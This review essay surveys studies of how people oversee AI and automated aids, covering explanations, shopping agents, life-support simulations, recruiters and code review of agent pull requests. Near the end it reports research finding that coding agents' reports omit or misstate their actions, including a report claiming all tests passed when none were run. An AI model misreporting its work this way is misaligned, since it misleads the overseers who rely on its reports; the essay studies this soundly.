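In the inequality, felt responsibility is something people have before they see an explanation, but seeing one might also change it. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) proposed that an explanation can make an AI look more like a decision-maker. If people can see how the AI reached an answer, they may hold it more responsible for the outcome and put less effort into checking.

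In their experiment, 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They could change their first answer after seeing the AI's. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate. The researchers manipulated the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and gave participants no feedback on their performance. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

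On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once in twelve cars, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one only 0.6 times. Matschak and colleagues then used a statistical model to trace several paths from perceived transparency to switches from right to wrong answers.

| Route from perceived transparency to harmful changes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
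| Through holding the AI more responsible | +0.22 |
| Through thinking the AI more competent | +0.21 |
| Total | +0.17 |

Among people who held the AI equally responsible and thought it equally competent, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful changes. Together, these two indirect effects outweighed the direct benefit. Neither indirect effect was statistically reliable for helpful changes.

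This is a mediation analysis, like the one Nyilasy and colleagues used for loan decisions, and it has similar weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanation, not people's opinions of the AI. Someone enthusiastic about AI might call it clear, competent and responsible, and follow it more often, without any of these opinions causing the others.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups gives much weaker support. Receiving an explanation had a correlation of 0.10 with holding the AI responsible, and about the same with harmful changes. Both are below the correlation of about 0.14 normally needed for statistical significance in a sample of 200. The experiment therefore showed that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but not that they shifted responsibility towards it or led people to make more mistakes.

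Another difficulty is that participants answered the questions about responsibility after they had judged all twelve cars. Someone who had followed the AI many times could accurately say that the outcome was largely due to its estimates. In that case, following the AI would have led to the high rating, rather than the other way round. Matschak and colleagues tested some alternative models, including one in which trust and responsibility affected each other, but none in which people's answers about the cars came first.

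The questions also measured how much people attributed to the AI, not how responsible they felt. One asked whether it should get "credit for most of what was accomplished". A person can give the AI most of the credit and still feel responsible, as many of Douer and Meyer's students did when working with a strong aid. *Aligning Minds and Machines* even suggests the opposite, since its explanations partly restored people's feeling of control in a simulated self-driving car.

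In a stronger test, researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that they will have to justify their answers afterwards, while keeping the AI's accuracy, the explanations and the payment the same for everyone. If those participants felt more responsible, the researchers could see whether they also opened more explanations, read them for longer and caught more of the AI's mistakes.

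## A shopping assistant that acts instead of recommending

An assistant that recommends a product leaves the shopper to add it to the basket, while one that acts adds it first and leaves the shopper to notice and undo any mistakes. If autonomy makes people less inclined to review, shoppers should watch the second kind less closely. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), a laboratory experiment from the University of Patras in Greece, compared the two kinds of assistant and recorded where people looked.

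The researchers recruited 80 adults and analysed data from 72. Each participant did three short tasks in a mock online shop, with an assistant in a chat window. Nobody paid for anything. In some tasks, the assistant only recommended a product and the participant did all the clicking. In others, it added the product to the basket, applied any coupon, chose the delivery option and opened the final review page. Participants could undo or change any of these steps. Everyone used both kinds of assistant, and the researchers varied the order.

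Half the participants saw brief statements of what the assistant recommended or had done. The other half also saw a preview of the steps and a short reason, such as the price, rating or delivery time.

### What the eye tracker measured

An eye tracker is a camera that estimates which point on a screen a person is looking at. The one in Patras took 60 readings a second. The researchers divided the screen into areas, including the chat window and the controls, where participants could see and change the basket, coupon and delivery option. They then calculated:

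- **Attention to the chat:** the share of looking time that went to the chat window.
- **Switches:** how often a person's gaze moved between the chat and the controls. Frequent switches suggest that someone is comparing the assistant's message with the order itself.
- **Verification latency:** the time between an action by the assistant and the person's first look at the updated basket or controls. This applies only when the assistant acted.

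Eye movements are a better indicator of reading than clicks, but they don't show whether a person judged what they saw. The researchers also recorded *overrides*, in which a participant reversed something, for example by removing a product or changing the delivery option.

| Average per task | Recommends, brief message | Acts, brief message | Recommends, preview and reason | Acts, preview and reason |
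|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 177 s | 150 s | 180 s | 150 s |
| Trust | 3.97 | 3.61 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Feeling of control | 4.59 | 4.03 | 4.68 | 4.83 |
| Unease | 3.72 | 4.44 | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| Tasks with an override | 33.3% | 57.4% | 31.5% | 55.6% |
| Looking time on the chat | 27.8% | 28.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% |
| Switches | 7.1 | 13.1 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Verification latency | – | 0.85 s | – | 0.52 s |

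People finished each task nearly half a minute faster with the acting assistant, but when its messages were brief, they trusted it less than the recommending assistant, felt less in control and were more uneasy. They also overrode something in 57% of tasks, compared with 33% with the recommending assistant. Their gaze switched between the chat and the controls almost twice as many times per task, even though the tasks were shorter, which works out to about 5.2 switches a minute instead of 2.4. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if autonomy simply made people complacent.

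The preview and reason changed people's feelings about the acting assistant more than their behavior. They now trusted it more than the recommending one and no longer felt less in control. According to the abstract, this fuller message "enhanced" unease, but the results tables show that it lowered unease by about half a point. It had no detectable effect on overrides. The people who gave the acting assistant the highest trust ratings still reversed something in more than half of their tasks.

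People with the fuller messages looked at the chat for longer than people with brief messages, perhaps because there was more to read. When the assistant acted, they also looked at the basket sooner and switched back and forth less. The researchers think the preview made checking more efficient by telling people what to look for, but it may instead have reassured them enough to check less. To tell these two possibilities apart, the researchers would have needed to plant mistakes and count how many people caught them.

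### How far the overrides can be trusted

Some of the rise in overrides may come from how the shop recorded them. Someone who dislikes a recommendation can choose another product without reversing anything, but once the assistant has acted, that person has to undo its choice. The researchers describe a measure that would help, whether the final order matched the assistant's recommendation, but report no results for it. The switches don't have this problem, although a basket that changes by itself may attract people's eyes whether or not they mean to check it.

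The researchers describe their questionnaires as five-point scales, yet one group's average trust rating was 5.12, which is impossible on such a scale. The direction of the differences in ratings may still be right, but their size is hard to interpret. One trust question asked whether participants had needed to double-check the assistant, and a "yes" lowered the trust score. Lower trust scores may therefore partly mean that people saw more need to check.

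The researchers write that the acting assistant "heightened perceived accountability", but they list no questions about accountability or responsibility. The closest measure is the feeling of control, which, as in Le and colleagues' experiments, is not the same as feeling responsible.

### Why people kept watching

Novelty is one likely reason. Sessions lasted 10 to 12 minutes, so each person used the acting assistant for only one or two tasks. About 29% of participants had never used AI for shopping. People tend to watch an unfamiliar machine closely, and the researchers acknowledge that longer use could lead to habit or complacency. Developers who have worked with coding agents for months are a better test of whether scrutiny falls.

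People could also undo a mistake with a click or two. In the cost-benefit terms used for explanations, a review is worth more when people can act on what they find. Many agents' mistakes can't be undone so easily. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures in people's interactions with agents, warns that greater autonomy gives users fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect and makes failures harder to reverse. Users have much less to gain from reviewing an agent's work after it has sent an email or paid an invoice.

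Low stakes explain the result less well. With no money to lose, participants had little reason to check at all, yet they checked the acting assistant more. They may have been expressing a preference, since sensible people can choose different headphones. Some may have objected to the assistant taking a step they hadn't asked for, even if they liked the result. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students new to handing tasks to agents, examines whether dissatisfaction comes from errors or from an agent exceeding its authority.

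Feeling less in control may even have made people more careful. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) found in three experiments that people took fewer risks when the level of automation was higher, and that a weaker sense of agency statistically accounted for this. They studied risk-taking, not review, but their result shows that feeling less in control need not make people careless.

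Automation doesn't always weaken that feeling either. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, people operated a tool continuously while automation contributed to the result. Their sense of agency grew with the level of automation, probably because the automation also helped them perform better, and began to fall only above 90%. The Patras shoppers, by contrast, had nothing to do after the assistant acted unless they objected.

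### Several hours with a reliable machine

People also adjust how much they check as they gain experience. Someone who checks a machine and finds nothing wrong checks a little less the next time, and even less after that if nothing bad happens. This *learned trust* differs from feeling less responsible because it is a belief about the machine, and it can be mistaken. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013), a statistical review of earlier experiments, describes operators who relied too much on automation that had worked properly for a long time before its first failure.

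Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave people hours instead of minutes with an automated aid. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, they had to find the cause and order the right repair. A quarter of them worked by hand. The others had an aid that diagnosed each fault, in one of three versions:

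- The diagnosing aid named the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The advising aid also listed what to do.
- The acting aid carried out the whole plan once the student confirmed it.

All three versions of the aid made the same diagnoses. In the main session, 18 were correct and the last one was wrong. The researchers had warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. To check a diagnosis, students clicked to open the relevant readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The computer logged what they opened and when, so the researchers could measure whether students opened a reading separately from how long they spent on it.

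Students with the acting aid accepted its diagnoses faster, ordering the correct repair after about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for the other two versions. When a fault was simple, they opened the necessary readings as thoroughly as the other students did. For the most complex faults, a full check also meant trying the controls and watching what happened, and this group was more likely to skip that step. Because their aid operated the controls after every repair order, they may have fallen out of the habit of using them.

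The extra autonomy did not lead more students to accept the wrong diagnosis. Five of the 14 students with the acting aid accepted it, compared with six with the diagnosing aid and seven with the advising aid. With such small groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. All three groups did much worse than the students working by hand, only one of whom misjudged the same fault.

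Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to detect the error. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, whereas those who missed it spent no longer than usual on each reading. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The Patras eye movements may not show what shoppers noticed either, since a shopper whose gaze moves to the basket thirteen times may still miss the wrong delivery date.

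Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with conflicting results about autonomy. When Sarter and Schroeder had pilots deal with ice forming on an aircraft, wrong information did more harm if the aid recommended a response than if it only described the ice. But Lorenz and colleagues, using almost the same life-support task as Manzey's team, found that people checked more when the aid would act unless they vetoed it. That aid always waited for a fixed time, so approving quickly didn't save any. In Manzey's 2012 study, students whose aid could act were able to finish sooner by confirming at once. Part of the apparent effect of autonomy may therefore depend on whether skipping the check saves time.

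### What one failure teaches

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 88 students used the acting aid, and half of them were shown a wrong diagnosis by the aid at the start. At the end of the session, the aid made a wrong diagnosis for everyone. Only two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail.

The early failure had a lasting effect on checking. In the groups that worked longest, students who had seen it opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. They kept checking at this rate even as their trust recovered, which took about 20 correct diagnoses. How carefully people check a machine therefore does not always match how much they trust it, as was also the case in Patras.

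Students followed the wrong diagnosis about as often after five correct ones (6 of 44) as after twenty (5 of 44). Learned trust would suggest a larger effect from the longer run. However, the longer run added only an hour and a half of work, and the researchers point out that such habits develop over months or years outside the laboratory.

They also stopped the simulation immediately after the final decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the information they needed. Four had opened it all but could not report it correctly. Three of these four remembered a gas flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

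Manzey and colleagues varied the aid's autonomy in the first experiment and people's experience of its reliability in the second. They did not ask participants how responsible they felt. A student who felt fully responsible could still have opened a reading and mistakenly seen what they expected.

### Checking after a robot has checked

Another explanation is *social loafing*, which means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. Here, the machine is the colleague. Psychologists find more social loafing when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague performs well, and when team members duplicate each other's work. These conditions often apply when a person double-checks a good agent.

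The idea that people feel less responsible is closer to social loafing than to learned trust. Social loafing should weaken if an organisation records what each person checked, even if the machine stays just as reliable, while learned trust should weaken after the person sees the machine fail, whether or not anyone is keeping a record.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people loaf when they work with a robot partner. The analysis covered 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board a person uncovered and for how long.

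Twenty-two students worked alone. The other 20 received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly already inspected, with red marks on the defects. The inspection was staged. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked.

Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2. No other measure differed detectably between the groups. Both uncovered around 90% of each board and took about the same time, speeding up from roughly 19 to 11 seconds per image. Both also said they had put in a lot of effort and agreed with the statement "I felt responsible for the task."

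This is the only one of these experiments to report both felt responsibility and a detailed record of checking. Students who searched after the robot did so less effectively than those who worked alone, but apparently felt just as responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse in the same way but paid less attention to what it revealed, much like the students who looked at readings without taking them in.

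The evidence for both results is thin. A single question put to 42 people could easily miss a modest difference in their sense of responsibility. The p-value of 0.029 reported for the difference in defects found appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would put it slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even if the gap is real, social loafing may not be the cause. Students working alone regularly found defects, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Those following the robot had gone through 240 images without finding any defect it had missed, so they had good reason to expect none in the images that followed. The researchers varied whether the work was shared, but sharing it also gave one group extensive evidence that the robot was reliable.

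Other studies of loafing have had mixed results. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people who double-checked chemical products after a human colleague who made almost no mistakes checked less over time and missed more defects. Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls and found no difference in performance between working alone and working with a robot, though people with the robot tended to report less effort. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on teams that include an AI, found that the AI's effect on loafing varied.

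### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

An AI's reliability can also affect people's effort without a long learning period. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and told those who received an AI how accurate it was. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct. The main analysis excluded the first 12 applications, which were for practice, and recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters with 32 applications each.

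The AI recommended whether to interview each candidate, but the recruiter always decided. The AI's autonomy therefore stayed the same, and only its accuracy varied. The table gives estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Followed the AI | Recruiter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 s | – | 72% |
| About 75% | 30 s | 53% | 75% |
| About 85% | 19 s | 74% | 74% |
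| Over 99% | 19 s | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect AIs spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. Dell'Acqua interprets the difference between the two AI groups as people "falling asleep at the wheel" when the AI is good. But the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder than usual, perhaps because they had to resolve more disagreements between its advice and their own view.

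Recruiters could click to open sections of each application, such as the candidate's education. The number of clicks did not differ reliably between the two imperfect AIs. Only the time recruiters spent differed, as in Mei and colleagues' study of nutrition facts.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. After seeing the AI's advice, the recruiter thinks a candidate is suitable with probability P. Further investigation has a cost C, measured on the same scale as the chance of being right, and always reveals the correct answer. Without it, the recruiter goes with whichever answer is more likely. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only when:

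C < P < 1 − C

If C is 0.1, the recruiter investigates candidates whose chance of being suitable is between 10% and 90%. A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in this range, so the recruiter investigates less. In the model, the recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they investigate everyone, or with a perfect AI, because there are no mistakes to catch. Errors occur only when the AI's accuracy is between these extremes, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions.

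The model assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters without an AI were right only 72% of the time. Recruiters with the stronger AI could have scored about 85% by accepting all its advice, but they scored about 74%. Rejecting good advice hurt their accuracy more than never checking the advice would have. Douer and Meyer's factory inspectors made the same mistake when they had a strong aid.

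The improvement in decisions with the weaker AI is also less certain than the difference in time. Its users gave correct answers only about one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance. The difference was borderline significant when Dell'Acqua used a ten-point score that also included recruiters' confidence.

Popular accounts have claimed more than the data support. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), states that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In Dell'Acqua's estimates, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI. Harvard's HBS AI Institute has since presented the experiment as relevant to agents that carry out whole workflows. It may be relevant if more autonomous agents are also more accurate, but the experiment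 did not test what happens when an AI does more of the work.

Dell'Acqua asked recruiters whether they "felt personally responsible" for their interview decisions. The paper includes the question in its appendix but doesn't report the answers. They could show whether recruiters with the stronger AI felt less responsible or saw less point in spending more time.

### Telling people that they are responsible

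No known study varies an AI's autonomy and measures both how responsible people feel and how they review its explanations. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) has a suitable design, but it is about privacy and trust. Its agent wrote messages for people and either waited for approval every time, asked only when it detected sensitive information, or sent everything itself. People could only watch the fully autonomous version, so if they felt less responsible, it might have been because they couldn't intervene.

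*Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job candidates with an AI's help, varied responsibility directly. It compared a control group with a group told that they were responsible for the decision and a group told that the system could make errors. If people fail to check because they feel less responsible, reminding them of their responsibility should have made them check more.

Telling people they were responsible made little difference in the first task. People in the responsibility group clicked an average of 14.5 times in a detailed view of the information, compared with 12.5 in the control group. The group that learned about possible errors clicked an average of 22 times, though they also spent about half as long as the control group on a less detailed view. Individuals varied widely within each group of about 30, so these averages are imprecise. They fit the life-support experiment,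 in which people checked more carefully after seeing the aid fail. But telling people they are responsible may not make them feel responsible, and it demands less of them than having to explain their decision to someone afterwards.

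## Reviewing code written by agents

The experiments with shopping assistants and automated aids lasted minutes or hours, but many software developers have worked with AI agents for months. They do much of their checking on *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project's code that others can review before the project adopts, or "merges", them. A reviewer can approve the changes, request corrections or just comment. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reviewer of an agent's pull request usually sees only the agent's description of its work and a *diff*, which shows the lines it added and removed. The paper adds that projects merge many agents' pull requests with minimal human review, although people remain accountable for the result.

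### Seven months of reviews

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers approve agents' code more often as they gain experience with it. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub between January and July 2025. The agents included GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests.

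Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts, or deciles. They also compared the first half with the second half.

| Measure | Early reviews | Late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, first and last decile | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes, first and last decile | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines per review, first and last decile | 1.01 | 0.79 |
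| Approvals, first and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median delay before the review, first and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers approved more, requested fewer changes and wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Individually, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

The rise of 14.5 percentage points between the first and last deciles probably overstates the typical change. The median reviewer left 17 reviews, so each decile contains only one or two. On GitHub, a person can comment on the first version of a pull request and later approve a corrected version, so many people's reviews may start with a comment and end with an approval even if their standards stay the same. The 6.7-point rise between the first and second halves is less sensitive to this.

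### Human-written code, calendar time and size

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards all code, Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. The approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The rate for agents' code was lower in January, at 30.7%, but by June it was about 10 points above the rate for human-written code.

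Reviewers therefore seem unlikely to have become more lenient in general, but the comparison does not follow the same people over time. Only 728 people reviewed both kinds of code, and 26 of them had reviewed enough agent-written code in both the early and late periods to be compared individually. Developers may also have learned to give agents the easy jobs and keep the hard ones, which would raise approvals of agents' code and lower approvals of the developers' own code.

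Agents improved during 2025, so approvals might have risen because the code got better. Yu and colleagues tried to separate this effect from that of reviewers' experience by fitting a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers. Approval became more likely with experience for 65% of them, holding the date constant, and more likely at later dates for only 46%, holding experience constant. The researchers conclude that experience drives the trend, but a reviewer's experience also grows over time, and 17 reviews are very few for separating the two effects.

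Experience with an agent can also improve the code it writes. One of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described constantly improving a file of instructions about the project that the agent reads. Reviewers who also direct the agent may approve more because they have learned to get better work from it.

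The median number of changed lines in a pull request stayed about the same from month to month, which counts against the idea that later changes were easier to approve. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty, since twenty lines that rename a variable need less thought than twenty lines that handle payments.

The rise was also clearest for Copilot, where approvals of the agent's code rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The estimates for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller, and all three intervals included zero. This may be because far fewer people had repeatedly reviewed those agents' code.

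### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good enough to approve. A growing backlog may have delayed their reviews and eventually pushed them towards approval. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting the code less after many uneventful reviews and approving it almost by reflex.

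The researchers think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, mainly because approvals rose as comments fell. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but still inspect the code as closely.

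That argument has two weaknesses. Comments on specific lines usually point out something to fix, so a reviewer who reads everything but finds fewer faults will also comment less. On the cost-benefit account, justified trust is also a good reason to inspect less.

The longer delays are ambiguous too, because they run from the opening of the pull request to its review and so include time spent waiting. A change that waits overnight and gets ten seconds of attention can have the same delay as one that a reviewer studies all evening.

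To choose between the explanations, researchers would need to know how good the code was. Suppose 70% of an agent's pull requests needed more work in January and 60% did in July. A reviewer with unchanged standards should then approve about 10 percentage points more of them in July. If 70% still needed work in July, the same rise in approvals would mean reviewers were approving more flawed code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, and that the rise they observed would be rational if the agents had improved.

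Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed up on the same reviewers in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* by studying the wording of 10,104 comments. They consider defects found after merging the cleanest test, but AIDev does not include them. Although reviewers wrote fewer comments, the average length stayed at about 17.5 words, and vocabulary, technical detail and actionable suggestions did not reliably decline. This fits reviewers who were still reading properly and found less to criticise, but a reviewer who skimmed most files and read one carefully could produce the same pattern.

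Neither paper measured how responsible reviewers felt.

### Reviews that leave no record

These figures would not include a reviewer who stopped leaving reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts how many pull requests in the same collection had any recorded review. Of 33,596 written by agents, 61% had none, 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

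Human-written code often gets little visible attention too. In projects that had both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. But about 26% of human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Comment counts can therefore overstate how much people evaluated the code. Duma and colleagues also caution that someone may read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything.

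Other evidence suggests that people examine agents' code more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. They may have reviewed the AI-generated code more carefully, or it may have needed more correction.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, 61% of whom said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. When part of a change remained uncertain, 44% said they would block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19% if a human had. Respondents also ranked eight review activities by time spent. Reading the description to understand the purpose of a change fell from an average rank of 3.0 for human-written code to 4.0 for AI-written code, while running the code rose from 6.0 to 4.9.

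If these answers reflect what people do, reviewers spend less time on the explanation because they don't trust it, and more time checking the code itself. In a study that measured only how long people read the explanation, this would look like neglect. But the survey relies on self-reports, and people can be poor judges of how they review.

Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label made no reliable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. This fits the view that people check less when checking takes more effort, whoever did the work.

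### Feeling careful and finding the error

*Looks Fine to Me* describes a controlled study of how well people review an agent's code. In 12 interviews before the study, some people said they had accepted an output without evaluating it and realised this only later, often after something went wrong. The researchers therefore wanted to compare how people believed they checked outputs with what they did.

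The analysis included data from 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and faulty code for the other two. One fault was visible, because it made the automatic checks fail and a comment explained the problem. The other was a *silent defect*, which passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

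The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | What it means | How they measured it | Result for silent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 | Average confidence of 4.13 |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to find or evaluate evidence | Reading code, running it, writing tests, questioning the agent | Extra checks in 65 of 71 attempts |
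| Effective | Whether people found and fixed the defect | Fixed or not fixed | Fixed in 28 of 71 attempts |

Participants missed most of the silent defects, although they nearly always did more than the required check. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence high, at 4 or 5.

Effective oversight depends on skill as well as care. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

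### A refund that the program ignores

In one task, the agent had to write a function that calculated how much each member of a business owed, using a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Suppose a member is charged €40 and later gets a €40 refund. The total should be zero, but the agent's function returns €40. Running the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal the error. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would give the right answer, because the function correctly ignores cancelled charges. To find the error, a participant had to test a charge with a matching refund or notice the mistake in the code.

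Nine of the 12 people who had this defect fixed it. In another task, the function was supposed to combine overlapping bookings for a room, but it also combined back-to-back bookings, such as 9 to 10 and 10 to 11. Only one person in 12 fixed that. Average confidence was 4.5 in the billing task and 4.1 in the booking task, so people had little sense of how much more likely they were to be wrong about the bookings.

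Across all six tasks, participants tested something specific to the requirements in 40 of the 71 attempts. In 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 of those and fixed it in 26, and two more defects were fixed in other ways. In five attempts, participants had the evidence but did not see what it meant, as happened to some of Manzey and colleagues' students with the life-support readings.

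The most common failure was checking the wrong thing. In the second round, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, people fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, in roughly 92% of attempts, but did better because more of those checks were relevant and they interpreted the evidence better.

### What the logs and eye movements revealed

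Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the gap does not show that five more minutes of reading would have helped.

Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they succeeded (62%) than when they did not (43%). They may have been reading or thinking. A system that treated pauses in typing as inattention could therefore interrupt people just when they were reviewing most carefully.

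Eye movements did not reliably indicate whether people fixed a defect. Across the whole group, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect, but among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, their eyes settled on more points per minute for the one they fixed. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure either.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence. Those 16 people rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they had fixed the defect. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a mistake may itself make people feel they were thorough.

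A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is very uncertain. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after a visible failure.

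This contrasts with Manzey and colleagues' experiment, where students who had seen the aid fail early on kept checking more. The kind of failure may matter. Their aid made a wrong diagnosis that the students had to discover from the readings, whereas here the automatic checks flagged the fault. Participants may have learned to expect a warning when something was wrong.

### What developers read

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) studied four software engineers as they used Cline, a coding agent that proposes a plan before it writes code. The engineers asked Cline for a program to find a particular Excel file and copy data from it. They were most engaged at the start, when they checked the files and answered Cline's questions, and three of them closely read the conversation and the plan.

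Participants' attention dropped once Cline began to write and run code. Two looked around the room while it worked. Another made the remark that gave the paper its title when faced with a screen of new text. At the end, participants mainly checked whether the Excel file looked right. One found inconsistencies in it and gave Cline clearer instructions until the output was correct.

Afterwards, without looking back at the code, none of the four could say how many functions it contained, and only two could explain what the first function did. Recalling the number of functions is a poor test of review, since a careful reader has no reason to count them, but not knowing what the first function does is more serious. Still, the job was small and its output was easy to inspect, and four people from one company cannot show how engineers generally behave.

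Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews suggest that experienced developers read selectively. They rarely watched an agent's reasoning or action log while the agent worked. Afterwards, many compared the result with the agreed plan, looked at test results instead of the code, or skimmed the summary and the diff. How much they read also depended on the project. One developer let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that had to work within a larger system.

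Developers can read every line of an agent's code without being able to check it fully. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted that they were not a good judge of Go.

Each of these shortcuts depends on the material being accurate. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions, using a collection of 5,851 coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only broad types of action, such as reading or editing a file.

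A summary can reasonably leave things out, because few people want to know about every file an agent opened. False claims are a bigger problem, because they can lead a developer to believe that a check took place when it did not. In one session, the report stated that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

Comparing the report with the plan may not reveal such problems. Agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps, and the further they departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than their actions. A developer who checks the report against the plan could therefore be most reassured when the log most needs checking. The measure is coarse, because a typical report made only four claims, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the plans, logs and reports.

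### Responsibility and unread code

These findings do not establish that developers read less because they feel less responsible. *Looks Fine to Me* discusses the mismatch between being responsible for code and not having written it, but its experiment did not measure felt responsibility or vary the agent's autonomy. One participant said they checked less because the tasks felt unimportant. Catalan and colleagues measured engagement, which can fall for other reasons, such as having too much text to read.

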